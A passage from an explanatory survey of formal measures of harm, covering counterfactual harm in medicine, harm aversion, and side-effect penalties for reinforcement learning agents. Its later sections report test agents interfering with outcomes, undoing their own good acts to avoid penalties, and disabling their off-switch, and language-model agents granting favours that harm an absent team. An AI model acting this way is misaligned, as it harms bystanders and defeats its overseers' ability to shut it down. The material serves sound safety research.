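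Carlson and colleagues change the case so that Batman would press one of the first two buttons only because they are on the left and he prefers to use his left hand. Without that preference he would have pressed the third or fourth, so the preference benefits him by itself. A beneficial group can't contain a smaller group that is beneficial on its own, so the preference and the pressing don't form a beneficial group. His liking for the first button doesn't help either if it comes entirely from his preference for his left hand. They also point out that Feit's condition follows from theirs, so accepting his is no reason to reject theirs.

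Even where a suitable group exists, it doesn't explain much. Suppose Batman whistles while pressing the second button, and would have died if he had done neither. Pressing the button and whistling then together benefit him. But this is another point in favor of pressing the second button, so it is even stranger to call that a harm while calling pressing the third button a benefit.

### Dangers and potential benefactors

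*Reasoning about Welfare-Affecting Capabilities in Concurrent Games* (Li and Lorini, 2026) defines benefit and harm symmetrically, without considering what would otherwise have happened. Its logic describes games in which every agent chooses an action at each step and these choices together determine the next state. A strategy specifies a group's actions after every possible history. Each agent ranks the infinite futures that could follow from the current state.

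Let $\text{Out}(s, F)$ be the set of futures that can occur if a group follows strategy $F$ from state $s$, whatever everyone else does. The strategy is strongly harmful to agent $i$ if

$$\text{Out}(s, F) \subseteq \text{Worst}_i(s),$$

where $\text{Worst}_i(s)$ contains the futures that $i$ ranks lowest. It is strongly beneficial if every future in $\text{Out}(s, F)$ is one that $i$ ranks highest. A group is a danger to another group if it has a strategy that is strongly harmful to every member of that group, and a potential benefactor if it has one that is strongly beneficial to every member. Both terms describe what a group could do, so a group can be a danger without ever harming anyone.

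In their example, robot 0 is in a room between two rooms with charging stations. Robot 1 guards the room on the right and robot 2 the room on the left, and each can block or free the way. Robot 0's goal is to reach a charging station at some point, and the guards' goal is to prevent it. If both guards block forever, robot 0 never gets there. The guards together are therefore a danger to robot 0 and a potential benefactor for themselves. Robot 1 by itself isn't a danger to robot 0, because robot 2 might free the way to the left.

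Li and Lorini also define a weaker notion of harm. A strategy weakly harms an agent if no future it allows is better for the agent than any future it excludes. Robot 1 weakly harms robot 0 by blocking forever, because this excludes only futures in which robot 0 reaches the room on the right, and nothing is better for robot 0 than reaching a charging station. The weak notion is very permissive, since a strategy that excludes no futures counts as both weakly harmful and weakly beneficial to everyone. The logic uses only the strong notions, which Li and Lorini can translate into an existing logic of strategic ability.

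The golf clubs example is also a problem for the strong notions. If Batman can only give Robin the clubs or keep them, keeping them guarantees Robin's worst outcome, so it is strongly harmful and Batman is a danger to him. If Batman could also break Robin's leg, keeping the clubs would no longer be strongly harmful, but breaking Robin's finger wouldn't be either. The logic has no default, so whether an action is strongly harmful depends on how bad the worst available outcome is.

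Li and Lorini also assume that each agent's preferences are stable and that no agent is ever indifferent between all its possible futures. Stability means that if an agent prefers one future to another at some state, it already had that preference at the previous state. Their example breaks these assumptions. Once robot 0 is in a room with a charging station, it has achieved its goal whatever happens next, so it is indifferent between all its futures, and so are the guards. Every future is then both the best and the worst for everyone. With these preferences, Li and Lorini's claim that robot 1 can make robot 0 a danger to the guards by letting it in is true only because every strategy then counts as strongly harmful.

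This would be fixed if robot 0 wanted to end up in one of the charging rooms permanently and the guards wanted to prevent that. The preferences would then meet the assumptions, the two guards would still be a danger to robot 0 at the start, and robot 0 would become a real danger to them once inside, because it could stay there. However, robot 1's blocking would no longer be weakly harmful, because it excludes some futures in which robot 0 enters the room on the right and later leaves for good. Stability also rules out any game in which an agent's ranking of the same futures changes during play, so the logic can't represent an act that harms or benefits people by changing what they want.

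## How much harm an action does, and how likely it is

A doctor has to choose a treatment before she knows how it will turn out, so she needs to know how much harm each option might do and how likely that harm is. A definition that only sorts acts into harmful and harmless is of limited use to her. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Either way, 80% of patients survive. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour the mild treatment because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it, whereas some of the patients who die after the risky treatment would have.

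### Expected harm and expected benefit

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action $\bar a$, which in this example is to give no treatment. Suppose the doctor takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$. The harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have had, and the sum is over its possible values $y^*$. Each term is how much better off the patient would have been (or 0 if she would not have been), weighted by the probability of $y^*$ given what actually happened. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit $b(a,x,y)$. Before acting, the doctor can compute the expected harm by averaging $h$ over the possible outcomes of $a$.

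The probabilities come from a causal model in which each patient has three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust (they would recover untreated), 40% are resistant to the mild treatment, and 20% are allergic to the risky one. A patient survives the mild treatment if she is robust or not resistant, and the risky treatment if she is not allergic. If survival has utility 1 and death 0, a treatment's expected harm is the probability that a patient dies with it and would have lived without it.

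- Only patients who are not robust die after the mild treatment, and they would have died untreated. The expected harm is 0.
- The risky treatment harms patients who are both robust and allergic. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The expected benefit is the probability that the treatment saves someone who would have died, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the mild treatment and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the risky one. The same formula applies after the event. If a patient died from the risky treatment, the harm is 0.5, because half of the allergic patients are robust.

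Harm, benefit and expected utility are connected by a theorem that takes one line to prove. For any two numbers $u$ and $v$,

$$\max\{0,u-v\}-\max\{0,v-u\}=u-v.$$

Let $u$ be the patient's utility under $a$ and $v$ her utility under the default action. Averaging both sides over all patients gives

$$\mathbb{E}[b\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x]=\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\bar a,x].$$

The gain in expected utility is therefore the expected benefit minus the expected harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for the mild treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the risky one, and both equal the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8. A doctor who maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm in the sense that she will accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

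### Harm aversion

To represent the doctors' preference, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm from the utility:

$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y).$$

An agent with harm aversion $\lambda$ accepts an extra unit of expected harm only for at least $1+\lambda$ extra units of expected benefit. The mild treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so an agent with any positive $\lambda$ prefers the mild one. Giving no treatment scores 0.5, so if the mild treatment is unavailable, the agent still prefers the risky one to no treatment as long as $\lambda$ is below 3.

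Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return whose mean and standard deviation are both $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

An assistant that maximises Alice's expected return multiplies her investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. The standard remedy in portfolio theory is to penalise variance, but an assistant that does this never makes the clever trade. As the penalty grows, it lowers the multiplier to 1.6 and then cancels the investment, because it treats market losses in the same way as losses it causes. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12, since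 the trade can't leave Alice worse off than the default. Below that, it also multiplies her investment by 20, because this raises her expected return by $1,900 and causes an expected harm of about $158.

Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve, $y$, from the daily dose in milligrams, $a$:

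$$y=\theta_1a+\theta_2f(a)+\varepsilon.$$

The function $f$ is a smooth curve that lets the effect level off at higher doses, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ vary at random, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The utility is the improvement, and the default action is a dose of zero. The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg can halve the expected harm while reducing the average effect by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%.

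The harm behind these percentages is small to begin with. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. This is why lowering the dose by 2 mg takes such a large λ. The figures also assume that the noise $\varepsilon$ would be the same for a patient with and without the drug, which no trial can test.

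### What outcome data leave open

A randomized trial comparing either treatment with no treatment would show that 80% of treated patients survive and 50% of untreated ones. It can't show how many patients the treatment harms, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Let $k$ be the number of patients in every 100 who die with the treatment and would have lived without it. The survival rates then determine the rest of the table.

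| | Would live untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with treatment | 50 − k | 30 + k | 80 |
| Dies with treatment | k | 20 − k | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

No entry can be negative, so $k$ can be anything from 0 to 20, and the expected harm anything from 0 to 0.2. In general, if a share $s_0$ of patients survive without treatment and a share $s_1$ survive with it,

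$$\max\{0,\,s_0-s_1\}\;\le\;\text{expected harm}\;\le\;\min\{s_0,\,1-s_1\}.$$

The mild treatment has $k=0$. The risky treatment has $k=10$, but only because allergy is independent of robustness in the model. If every allergic patient were robust, $k$ would be 20. If none were, $k$ would be 0. The treatment would then count as harmless even though it kills a fifth of its patients, because the disease would have killed them anyway, which is a statistical version of the preemption problem.

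Richens and colleagues suggest replacing the harm with its upper bound when the causal model is unknown. The agent then never accepts more harm for a given benefit than its λ allows. But the upper bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so a doctor who used it could no longer tell them apart.

Their main theorem is about objectives that don't take counterfactuals into account. They call an objective factual if it is the average of some score $J(a,x,y)$ that depends only on the act, the circumstances and the outcome. Expected utility is factual, and so are the rewards that standard machine learning algorithms maximise. An act is needlessly harmful here if another act has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. (Richens and colleagues say "strictly harmful", which is unrelated to the strict harm that Beckers and colleagues define.) The theorem is that for every factual objective,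 there is a change in how outcomes come about after which maximising the objective can lead to needlessly harmful acts, even if the agent retrains after the change. It assumes that there are at least two acts besides the default, and that none of the three is better than another regardless of the outcome.

The table shows why a factual objective can recommend needless harm. Suppose an agent must choose between treatments A and B, which both have an 80% survival rate. B has $k=10$, while A has $k=20$ in one possible world and $k=0$ in another. Because the survival rates don't differ between the worlds, any factual objective ranks A and B the same way in each. It therefore recommends needless harm in the world where A has $k=20$ if it prefers A, and in the world where A has $k=0$ if it prefers B. Scoring deaths after one treatment as worse than deaths after the other avoids this in only one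 of the two worlds.

Maximising $V$ never leads to a needlessly harmful act if λ is positive, because an alternative with at least as much utility and less harm would score higher. But this result assumes that the causal model is known, and an agent that knew only the survival rates in these two worlds could not calculate the penalty. The theorem therefore shows that avoiding harm reliably requires causal knowledge that outcome statistics don't contain. It proves that a troublesome change exists, but not that one is likely.

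Whether doctors should use a quantity that trials can't measure is a matter of dispute in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatment to the individual patient. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in the expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, describe the debate, though they have a stake in it as the authors of a rival measure. By their account, Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule, which is to treat if and only if treatment raises the average chance of recovery. Mueller and Pearl think that "first do no harm" requires giving more weight to the probability of harm, $P(H)$, than to the probability of benefit, $P(B)$. Dawid and Senn take them to be proposing a rule of the form

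$$\text{treat if and only if}\quad P(B)>(1+\lambda)\,P(H).$$

The average effect equals $P(B)-P(H)$, so the standard rule is the case where λ = 0. Sarvet and Stensrud agree with Dawid and Senn. They consider a more general setting with any number of treatments and outcomes, where the standard rule becomes maximising expected utility.

With the numbers above, a doctor who knows the full model and follows the proposed rule gives the risky treatment rather than nothing if 0.4 > (1 + λ) × 0.1, which means λ is below 3. A doctor who knows only the survival rates has to allow for the worst case, where the harm is 0.2 and the benefit is 0.5, but she still gives the treatment if λ is below 1.5. The survival rates are therefore enough for a moderately harm-averse doctor. The disagreement seems to matter only when λ is above 1.5, because her decision then depends on something the trial can't show.

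A similar limit applies to an observer who wants to know how much harm an agent thinks it is doing. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that acts on an internal model of the world. The observer can see its decisions and their results, but not the model. They assume that the system maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of each decision. If $Y_d$ is the utility (0 or 1) that would follow decision $d$, the harm the system expects from $d$ relative to a default $d_0$ is

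$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,Y_{d_0}-Y_d\}\big],$$

where the average is taken over the system's own model. Bellot and colleagues conclude that behaviour narrows down this quantity without fixing it. If the system gives the risky treatment and the default is no treatment, their definition again allows anything from 0 to 0.2. (The formula printed in their theorem gives 0.3 to 0.5, which is the range for patients who survive either way, so it appears to contain a slip.) The system might believe that all the patients it kills would have lived, or that none of them would have, and it would make the same decisions. They find that behaviour is even less informative about fairness. On a counterfactual measure of how unfair the system believes its decisions to be, perfect fairness is compatible with anything an observer could see.

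### Choosing the default action

The default action is compared with itself, so its expected harm is 0 in every model. This leads to the earlier objection about the doctor whose standard prescription causes an allergic reaction.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a point of comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to do. A treatment's average effect is also 0 if we compare the treatment with itself, but that doesn't mean the treatment has no effect. To find out whether the risky treatment harmed a patient who died of it, we should compare it with no treatment, even if guidelines require the risky treatment. The harm is then 0.5.

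They accept that they have no general method for choosing the default, and leave the choice to whoever is asking about harm. Their examples show that this choice can change the amount of harm. Suppose guidelines require the mild treatment, but a doctor fails to give it and the patient dies. The natural default is the mild treatment, which would have saved 60% of such patients, so the harm is 0.6. If a bystander with no duty of care fails to treat the same patient, the natural default is no treatment, so the harm is 0. The patient goes untreated and dies in both cases, so only the doctor's duty accounts for the difference. This measure therefore can't be used to derive duties from facts about harm.

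Richens and colleagues also let the user choose which causal paths count. To calculate path-specific harm, they replace the act with the default action but let the change spread only along the chosen paths. Variables on the other paths keep their actual values. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Let $A$ and $E$ be 1 if Alice and Eve steal the clubs, and $B$ be 1 if Bob still has them. Then

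$$E=1-A,\qquad B=1-\max(A,E).$$

If we set $A$ to 0 and let the other variables change in response, Eve steals the clubs, so the total harm is 0. If we set $A$ to 0 but hold $E$ at its actual value of 0, Eve doesn't steal the clubs and Bob keeps them, so the direct harm is 1.

This resembles how the definition of actual cause holds some variables fixed, except that the user decides which ones. Richens and colleagues argue that the user has to make this choice because two cases can have the same equations but require different answers. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. In both cases we can score Bob's outcome as 2 if nobody does anything to him, 1 after what Alice does and 0 after what Eve would have done. The direct harm is 2 − 1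 = 1, while the total harm is 0 because Bob would have ended up at 0 if Alice hadn't acted. Most people would say the thief harmed Bob, and Richens and colleagues think the shooter intuitively did not. They therefore use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting.

They use total harm in the second case because Alice shoots Bob precisely for the effect this has on what Eve does. But that is Alice's motive, and the model does not include motives. Beckers and colleagues object that the account does not determine when to use a path-specific measure. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who estimate treatment effects also have to specify a baseline and a set of paths, and nobody regards that as a defect. The comparison is fair for a researcher, who can report several effects, but less helpful for a court that has to decide whether Alice harmed Bob.

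### Comparing an act with every alternative

Beckers and colleagues turn their own definition into a measure that uses a default utility $d$ instead of a default action. If an act causes outcome $o$ rather than $o'$, the harm relative to $o'$ is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,\,U(o'))-U(o)\}.$$

The harm the act does is the largest such value over all alternative acts and outcomes that meet the conditions for causation. Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, a 20% tip is customary, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and can't tip any other way. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because $5 was the most she could have given. If she had $30, any tip of $20 or more would do no harm, although only $30 would maximise the waiter's utility.

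For the two treatments, they take being cured as the default and assume that the effects of each treatment and of no treatment are independent. The risky treatment then harms 20% of patients, because it causes every death that follows it, even when the disease would have killed the patient anyway. The mild treatment also has a 20% death rate, but it causes a death only if another option would have saved the patient. The risky treatment would have saved 80% of those who die, so the mild one harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. By the same reasoning, giving no treatment harms 46% of patients, those who die untreated but would have been saved by at least one treatment.

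| | No treatment | Mild | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected harm, Richens and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm, Beckers and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

Beckers and colleagues object to assigning zero harm to giving no treatment. They argue that if leaving every patient untreated harms nobody, we would have to prefer it to the risky treatment, which goes against medical practice. This would follow if doctors only minimised harm, but Richens and colleagues also count expected utility, so they would prefer no treatment only if λ were above 3.

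Richens and colleagues object in turn to the 16% figure for the mild treatment. The mild treatment never lowers anyone's chances compared with no treatment, and it counts as harmful only because the risky one exists. If the risky treatment were withdrawn, the mild one's harm would fall to 0, even though its effects on patients would not change. They point out that when a drug works less well than another for some patients, people usually call it less effective for them, not harmful.

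They also argue that a default utility can't always replace a default action. Suppose Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know this and has no obligation to Bob, decides not to give him her clubs, and Eve robs him. Eve's robbery harms Bob only if his default utility is higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice harmed him too, since he would have been better off with the clubs. Default actions avoid this result because they can differ between agents. Eve's can be not robbing Bob and Alice's can be keeping her clubs, whereas Bob's default utility is the same whoever's act we are judging.

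In another of their cases, Bob has $1, Alice steals it, and Eve gives him $1 out of pity. He ends up where he started, so with a default of $1 the theft does him no harm. Beckers and colleagues could count the full dollar as harm only by setting the default at $2 or more, which Bob had no reason to expect. The path-specific measure holds Eve's gift fixed and gives a harm of 1. If the gift were not held fixed, Richens and colleagues would also find no harm, because Eve would not have given Bob anything if Alice had not robbed him.

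A practical difference is that Beckers and colleagues' measure requires searching through alternative acts and sets of variables to hold fixed. They prove that the search time is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables, but don't expect this to matter much because most models of interest are small. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so nobody could search through them one by one.

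### Uncertain outcomes and many people

If nobody knows how an act will turn out, the obvious measure is its expected harm, the average over all possible contexts weighted by their probability. Beckers and colleagues show that minimising expected harm can lead to different choices from maximising expected utility. Suppose medication would keep a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would restore her to 1 but has a probability $p$ of killing her, which is a utility of 0. Surgery has the higher expected utility whenever $p$ is below 0.5. If the default is 1, it also has the lower expected harm, since its expected harm is $p$ and medication's is 0.5. But if the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5$p$, so minimising expected harm favours medication even when surgery has the higher expected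 utility.

Beckers and colleagues think this expresses the idea that one shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. But the result holds however small $p$ is. A patient with a one-in-a-million chance of dying in surgery would still have to stay on medication for life, unless her doctor also counted the benefit of a cure. They define benefit as whatever exceeds a second default, which may be higher than the default for harm. For example, a child's birthday present might be disappointing below $15 and generous above $20, and a present between those prices would neither harm nor benefit the child.

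They also think that average harm sometimes fails to match people's preferences. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. A fast, safe trip has utility 1, a slower one 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, yet in the example most people prefer the speed limit even when they know the risks. Beckers and colleagues therefore apply a weighting function $w$ to the probability of each context $u$:

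$$\text{weighted expected harm}=\sum_u w(P(u))\times\text{harm in } u.$$

If $w$ gives a probability of one in two million zero weight, driving at the speed limit has the lower weighted harm. For other risks, people overweight small probabilities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died as a result.

That example also shows why a policymaker might not want to copy the weights people use, and Beckers and colleagues agree that describing those weights doesn't settle which ones to adopt. Another difficulty is technical. The formula weights each context separately, so the result depends on how finely the modeller divides the contexts. A one-in-a-thousand risk of death could disappear if the model split it into a thousand accidents, each with a one-in-a-million probability.

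Weighting helps with a puzzle from Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems worse than any number of moderate headaches. Five million moderate headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people drive to the pharmacy for headache pills. Yet exposing five million people to that risk seems worse than one death, since we would expect five of them to die. These judgements form a circle. Beckers and colleagues point out that Norcross illustrates the risk with driving to the pharmacy in one comparison and with poisonous gas spreading through a city in the other. If people ignore the familiar risk of driving and overweight the frightening risk of gas, the two cases involve different amounts of weighted harm and there is no circle. This explains why people make these judgements, but it doesn't show that they are right to treat equal risks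 differently.

The simplest way to measure harm to a whole population is to add up the harm to each person. Beckers and colleagues argue that this already avoids a notorious result of maximising total utility, which is that a hospital should kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, if his organs would save five patients who will otherwise die. They say that if the default is for everyone to continue in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. But if "continue" means that the five patients stay alive in their present condition, letting them die when killing Billy would have saved them leaves them below their default, so by the definition it harms all five. Leaving Billy alone harms nobody only if each patient's default is no better than the death he is heading for.

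Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. A policy that does one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems much worse if they all belong to one disadvantaged group than if they are a random sample. Beckers and colleagues therefore list in advance the groups that a policy should not single out, which can include very small groups or even individuals. If the average harm to any listed group exceeds the population average by more than a set amount $\beta$, they add a penalty $\alpha$ to the total harm. With a large enough $\alpha$, a policy that singles out no listed group always ranks above one that does. The penalty is the same however many groups a policy singles out and however badly it treats them, so if every available policy singles out some group, only the total harm matters.

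## Side effects on the world and the loss of options

Every measure in the previous section needs a utility function, and often nobody has one. Someone who builds a robot to carry a box across a room will reward it for delivering the box but may not think to penalize it for breaking a vase in its path. Computer scientists call this kind of damage a side effect. They have tried to limit side effects without a theory of well-being, by measuring how far an agent's actions move the world from a baseline state.

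Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, do this for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. If $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ the state an action leads to and $s'_{t+1}$ the baseline state, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}),$$

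where $d$ measures how far the state deviates from the baseline and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty doesn't forbid anything. An agent that earns enough for making an omelette will still break eggs, but it will go around a vase if the detour costs only a few seconds.

### Three baselines

The *starting state* baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had replaced only its latest action with doing nothing. Similar choices came up for harm to persons, but here the comparison covers the whole world.

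Suppose a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a customer, and the agent's task is to reach a square elsewhere in the room. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. An agent with the starting state baseline can therefore avoid a penalty by taking the plate off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The two inaction baselines don't create this incentive, because the customer would eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

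In another case, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline the vase is broken, so the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. If 15 steps remain and the penalty is 1 per step that differs from the baseline, leaving the vase safe brings a total penalty of 15. Putting it back on the belt, so that it breaks three steps later, reduces the total to about 3. The agent therefore collects its reward and then destroys the vase, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once for the rescue. The rescued vase is then part of the next baseline, and putting it back would bring a second penalty.

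| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase about to fall off the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi away | rescues the vase and leaves it safe |
| Inaction | leaves the sushi alone | rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi alone | rescues the vase and leaves it safe |

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects on its own. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. This can be fixed by predicting what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing more, and comparing the two predictions.

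### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent can still reach. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps it takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$ under a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

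$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant states count as less reachable. If $\gamma=1$, $R$ is simply the highest probability of ever getting to $y$. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states. If the world has $m$ possible states, $x$ is the actual one and $b$ is the baseline, the penalty is

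$$d(x;b)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}.$$

A world that contains only two vases, each intact or broken, has four states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the states, so with $\gamma=1$ the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of them, so the penalty is 3/4.

This distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking two, but in a world of this kind the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1-2^{-k}$. The tenth vase adds less than a thousandth to the penalty, so an agent that has already done a lot of damage still has little reason to stop.

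Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could expect to collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted, and let $\varnothing$ be doing nothing. The method, called attainable utility preservation, replaces the task reward $R$ with

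$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and an action changes these values to 4 and 12. The absolute changes add up to 6 + 2 = 8 out of 20, so with $\lambda=0.67$ the penalty is $0.67 \times 8/20$, or about 0.27.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses, which matters when the agent is about to be switched off. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the off-switch raises almost every $Q_i$. If the formula penalised only losses, the agent could do this without a penalty.

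Both groups tested their methods in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and 30 random auxiliary reward functions. The table shows which agents achieved the best available outcome. In these tests, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and discounting.

| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off-switch working | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets pallet pass |
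|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, starting state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same, penalising losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Random goals work even though none of them is about crates or people, and Turner and colleagues found that as few as five were enough. They take this as evidence that abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

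Krakovna and colleagues' tests in 2018 also favoured the stepwise baseline. Scores ran from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the ideal. On the sushi belt, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting state baseline and close to 1 with the inaction and stepwise baselines. On the vase belt, every penalty did well with the stepwise baseline, while discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline.

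### Undoing good effects and bad ones

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argued against the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would let the vase break, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to close the door. Similarly, if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

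Their alternative uses the inaction baseline again. It rewards the agent for still being able to complete future tasks, but only tasks it could also have completed had it done nothing. If the agent needs $n$ steps to reach a goal and would have needed $n'$ had it done nothing until now, the goal contributes $\min(\gamma^{n},\gamma^{n'})$. They prove that in a world without chance, an agent with no other reward can't do better than doing nothing, so it has no incentive to interfere.

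In tests, agents that calculated this reward exactly never interfered with the sushi when the reward included the baseline, but did so in every episode when it didn't. Agents that used a learned approximation of the reward interfered an average of 0.05 times per episode with the baseline and 0.64 times without it. In a puzzle with two boxes that the agent could push into irrecoverable positions, the exact method reduced side effects from 2 per episode to 0. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but the approximation reduced side effects from 3 per episode to about 1.

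But closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the effect of the agent's own earlier act and bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. The agent has an incentive to do both under the inaction baseline and neither under the stepwise baseline. To distinguish the two acts, we have to say that an intact vase is better than a broken one.

Counting only lost reachability does this indirectly, because an agent can break an intact vase but can't mend a broken one. In the 2018 tests, this stopped agents with the inaction baseline from putting the vase back on the belt, but only when reachability was undiscounted. The 2020 method also uses discounting, and its tests didn't include the vase on the belt. Penalising only losses also has the drawback that Turner and colleagues identified. In the 2018 tests, agents penalised this way disabled their off-switch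 when they had the inaction baseline.

### What later work has shown

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible outside very small worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the whole state. Researchers also still disagree about how to design these measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes, a choice Turner and colleagues had argued against.

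Some recent work keeps the form of the penalty but calculates it differently. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the values $Q_i$ with scores from any set of evaluators, which can include smaller models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents could do each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty for such favours reduced harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among the favours designed as traps. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the reduction in harm came from agents helping less. The penalty was for harm to the team rather than for change in general, so the researchers had to define harm first.

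According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on unrequested changes by language-model agents has mostly tested models rather than trained them to avoid such changes. *HarvestBench* (2026) is one such test. The agent has to spend fuel to avoid killing animals, and its task never mentions the harm.

### What other agents can still do

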